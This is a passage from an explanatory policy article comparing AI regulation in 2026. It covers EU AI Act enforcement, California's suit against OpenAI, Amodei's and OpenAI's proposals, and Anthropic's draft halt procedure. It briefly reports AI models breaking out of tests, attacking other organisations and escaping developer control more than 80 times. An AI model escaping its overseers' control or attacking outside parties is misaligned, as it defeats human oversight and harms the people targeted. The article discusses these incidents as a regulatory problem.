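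| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Disclosure, and carrying out the developer's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million | Not under this law |

One fine is likely to deter much more than the other. OpenAI was reportedly earning $40 billion a year in August, so a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion. A one-in-six chance of that fine would deter a developer that could save $200 million by skimping on safety. To fine a developer $200 million under SB 53, California would have to prove 200 violations.

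Mowshowitz worries that developers will submit one document for the law and another "for real" if they need to. He sees a sign of this in Anthropic's decision to write one framework to comply with SB 53 and keep its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Having two documents doesn't prove that the company is insincere in either, but an official who can check only the legal one may learn little about what guides the company's decisions.

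### The first enforcement

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. In late August it sent formal requests for information to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). A false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

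In October the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg, that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. The companies may argue that the tests fall under the Act's exemptions for research. The sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. The Commission had fined neither company over the incidents by the start of December.

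American states have gone to court, and Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a whole community. Both are general laws much older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

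In the complaint, Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities named, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible sum for the company, though a judge could count violations in ways that produce a far larger total. Whatever the total, the other remedies matter more. Bonta also wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and order OpenAI to change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

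Eight other states had already sued OpenAI in October, mostly over harm to children and misleading claims about safety. Some went further, including Arkansas, which asked a court to halt "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. An order like that would control testing directly, which no customer can do, and would come before a catastrophe. But the states sued only after a public failure, and a judge would have to decide which safeguards are adequate without a statute that defines them.

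### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his outline for federal legislation on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest summary:

- Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or reviewers it authorises, would test models and audit developers. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
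- Independent evaluators would work inside each developer with access close to an employee's.
- After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Officials could extend the wait.
- Models at a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or officials could stop their training or deployment.

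Unlike SB 53, this would cover every decision from the training run onwards and give officials the power to say no. States could set stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz supports the first two principles but doubts they are strong enough yet to constrain companies, because Amodei doesn't settle who decides whether a risk assessment is good enough. He suspects that a reluctant company could easily game a required report.

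The waiting period would be easier to check, because an inspector can verify a date more reliably than a risk assessment. It would limit the pace of development and give people time to study a model before its successor depended on it. Developers could try to get around it by releasing a large improvement as several small ones, none of which counted as "much more capable". The law would therefore need to measure the combined improvement across releases.

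### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, in a memo credited to Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want the industry to share two principles, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The first is to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve. The second is to require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly well-behaved system could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

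This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show that its product was safe enough. Under most product law, an official has to show that a product is dangerous. It is also the proposal most directly aimed at a safety result, provided somebody can measure both capability and safety.

For capability, OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

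(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

The scores can mislead, however. Suppose a second model splits each word into two pieces and gives each correct piece a probability of 50%. Its perplexity per piece is 2, although it still gives the whole word only 25% and is no better at predicting text. Scoring both models by the letter on the same text would fix this, but perplexity would still miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this second fault and says scores are hard to compare between labs, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published because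 it calculated them with internal code.

For safety, OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, notes that Pachocki had proposed common limits a week earlier without giving the first limit or a date for it. The memo also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Until someone settles these points, a developer could endorse both principles without changing any of its decisions.

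### Who could stop a model under the Anthropic draft?

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would require developers to test their models, publish findings and hire independent evaluators. The debate has mostly been about how the government could stop a dangerous model.

An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Secretary would then have to approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington, as Wiblin describes. The government would have to prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would give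 no special weight to the government's view, and any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again.

To keep a model switched off for a year, the government would have to win nine times. If it had an independent 90% chance each time, it would have only a 39% chance of winning all nine. Wiblin also points out that the word "imminent" might exclude a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year.

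Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the bill would require the judge to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, but not the harm of letting the developer continue. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects his criticism and others. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but noted that evaluators would need no government licence, so they might compete to offer developers the least troublesome audit.

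Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to urgent workplace safety cases, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz answered that the workplace procedure is quicker than Cimino implies, because a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case. He thinks a law on frontier AI should likewise let the government stop a model before arguing the case.

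Mowshowitz does welcome one part of the draft, which would let a court stop a developer from using a model internally as well as from releasing it. Amodei's November principles already go further than the draft in some respects.

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the summer. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Bullock judges that it would give officials much more power than Anthropic's draft would to write detailed rules and act in an emergency. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

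### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than any of the companies by permanently banning superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as "AI too powerful for humans to control" in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Under a ban, no American developer could gain by being careless or by reaching superintelligence first. Officials would not have to judge whether each new safeguard was adequate, but they would have to judge whether a model was too powerful to control, ideally before anyone had trained it. That would be difficult because developers can't reliably predict what a training run will produce. A cautious regulator would therefore set the limit well below superintelligence, and might forbid some useful and harmless models. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable,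 partly because authoritarian states might continue development.

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Who could stop a model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Assess risks, accept reviewers, wait between models and meet safety standards | An agency, under a clear procedure | Who sets the standards, and how strict they are |
| OpenAI's memo | Prove its safeguards before passing each threshold | Not settled | The thresholds and their enforcement |
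| Anthropic's draft bill | Test, disclose and hire an evaluator | One court, at the Commerce Secretary's request | Risks that are serious but not imminent |
| Sanders and Casar | Never build superintelligence | The ban would apply to everyone | How to tell in advance which models it covers |

### Agreements between rivals

Developers could try to set limits without waiting for Congress, but US antitrust law might hinder them. It forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement.

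Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on engineers competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and judges could not make an exception wherever competition seemed dangerous.

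Joint safety work also warrants some suspicion. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to delay the equipment for years. The case ended in a settlement. AI developers could likewise agree that none of them would adopt an expensive safeguard before the others.

Altman wrote in September that companies don't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before giving the public more confidence, according to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He is probably right about anything a company can do alone, such as inviting auditors or writing a safety case (a structured argument that a planned training run is safe). Pachocki's common limits are different because they would involve rivals promising one another not to build certain models.

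Congress could exempt such promises. Ideally, the exemption would cover only named safety measures and an official would supervise its use, so that companies couldn't use it to fix prices or shelve safeguards. Congress had not passed an exemption by the start of December. A law that set the limits itself would avoid this problem, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another.

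### Would the largest companies write the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by frightening people. A draft presidential order from the following month blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*. Smaller developers have reason to worry about rules that larger ones helped write. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) includes the Canadian developer Cohere among the competitors that have opposed the big companies' calls for regulation.

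Rules can unintentionally strengthen large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the effects of the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018. In the short run, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. The market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share.

Exemptions for small firms reduce this danger. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Among the companies covered, the burden would fall hardest on a challenger that had just crossed the thresholds. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company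 earning $500 million and 0.05% from one earning $40 billion.

The large companies also don't all want the same rules. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Google wants developers to self-certify to an industry-funded body supervised by the government. Meta rejects government review before release and argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. OpenAI supports audits but hadn't said, in the policy papers the researchers examined, whether the government's testing centre should be able to halt a release.

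So far, the stronger evidence of regulatory capture concerns weak rules. Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and made it hard for the federal government to stop the company. It would have posed little threat to small rivals, but it would have left people exposed to harm from dangerous models.

### Do regulators know enough, and can they act in time?

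In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the facts to make complicated trade-offs, and that a technology's effects may be hard to foresee until it is too late to control them. Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws for this reason. Amodei argues that rules written in 2023 would probably have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers.

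Disclosure laws are partly a way for officials to learn, and access to developers' data can make up for much of the experience they lack. METR had never trained a frontier model, yet after eleven weeks with Anthropic's data it found an acceleration that Anthropic's public report had understated. No comparable evidence yet shows that a government office can judge a frontier model well. The AI Office has published no safety finding against a developer, so it is unknown whether its staff would notice a careless developer.

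The complaint that regulation is slow is correct. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released, and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. In an amendment that year, the EU also postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as those built into regulated products, to 2027 and 2028. Governments can act much faster under powers they already hold. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, and it lifted the restrictions on June 30. Governments should therefore give an agency broad powers before it needs them.

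### Could governments abuse the power to block?

Broad powers are also easier to abuse. When the government cut off Anthropic's models in June, it was already in dispute with the company over the Pentagon's use of Claude. The government may have been sincerely worried about the models, but a developer that has been through this has good reason to want a judge involved. Bullock, too, thinks it could make sense to weaken the emergency powers if you distrust the president who would hold them.

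Several designs would make the power harder to abuse without making it useless. Amodei's June proposal would limit it to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others) and add protections against political favouritism. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general ask the court for an order as well, so that a friendly Commerce Secretary couldn't shield a reckless company. This would reduce favouritism, but it wouldn't prevent persecution because more officials could start a case.

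Under the workplace-safety law, a judge can grant an emergency order without hearing the employer, but it lasts at most five days, after which both sides must be heard. A similar but longer order for AI might keep a model off for two weeks while the government made its case. A wrongly halted developer would lose two weeks, which is much easier to repair than a catastrophe. No country has used such a procedure on a frontier model, so there is no evidence of how often officials would misuse it.

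### Would developers move abroad?

California is the best test so far of whether rules drive developers away, and investors have kept investing there. SB 53 has been in force throughout 2026, and the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The newspaper describes this both as about 90% of the American total and as three times what all other states received together, which would be 75%.

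This is weak evidence about stricter laws. SB 53 costs developers little, and half the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had their headquarters and staff in San Francisco. A law that could stop a training run would give a company a much stronger reason to leave, and no state or country has tried one for long enough to show what would happen.

The EU applies its rules to any model sold there, wherever the developer trained it, so a company can't avoid them by moving abroad unless it also gives up European customers. A limit on training is harder to enforce this way, because a developer could train and use a model in another country without selling it in the EU.

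Existing foreign rivals are a more serious concern than developers who move abroad. In the example at the start of this section, a law that binds only one developer leaves it with nothing if the other stays careless. Amodei proposes export controls on advanced chips, which slow Chinese developers, and international coordination. He also argues that American developers have a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz thinks the lead is even larger. If they are right, the United States could slow down by some months and stay ahead, but a permanent limit would need an agreement with China.

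### Officials who answer to voters

A regulator can use its powers only if someone in office wants it to. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt. The president can fire the secretary at any time, and Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI. A future president could appoint someone stricter, so a developer planning a two-year project might expect the rules to change halfway through. An independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms would be steadier, though politicians would still choose its leaders and set its budget.

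All nine states that have sued OpenAI elect their attorneys general. These officials may win votes by acting after a widely reported break-in. They would probably win fewer by quietly making a developer fix its testing before anything went wrong, for the same reason that presidents gained votes from disaster relief but not from preparedness. People in other countries, who might suffer just as much from an accident, cannot vote for any of these officials.

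Someone who has never bought an AI product and can't vote where its developer is based may still be able to sue that developer for harm, without needing an official's permission. SB 53 doesn't add to this right, because it lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation but leaves the attorney general to enforce its safety duties. Someone injured by a model has to rely on ordinary liability law, and can usually sue only after the injury.
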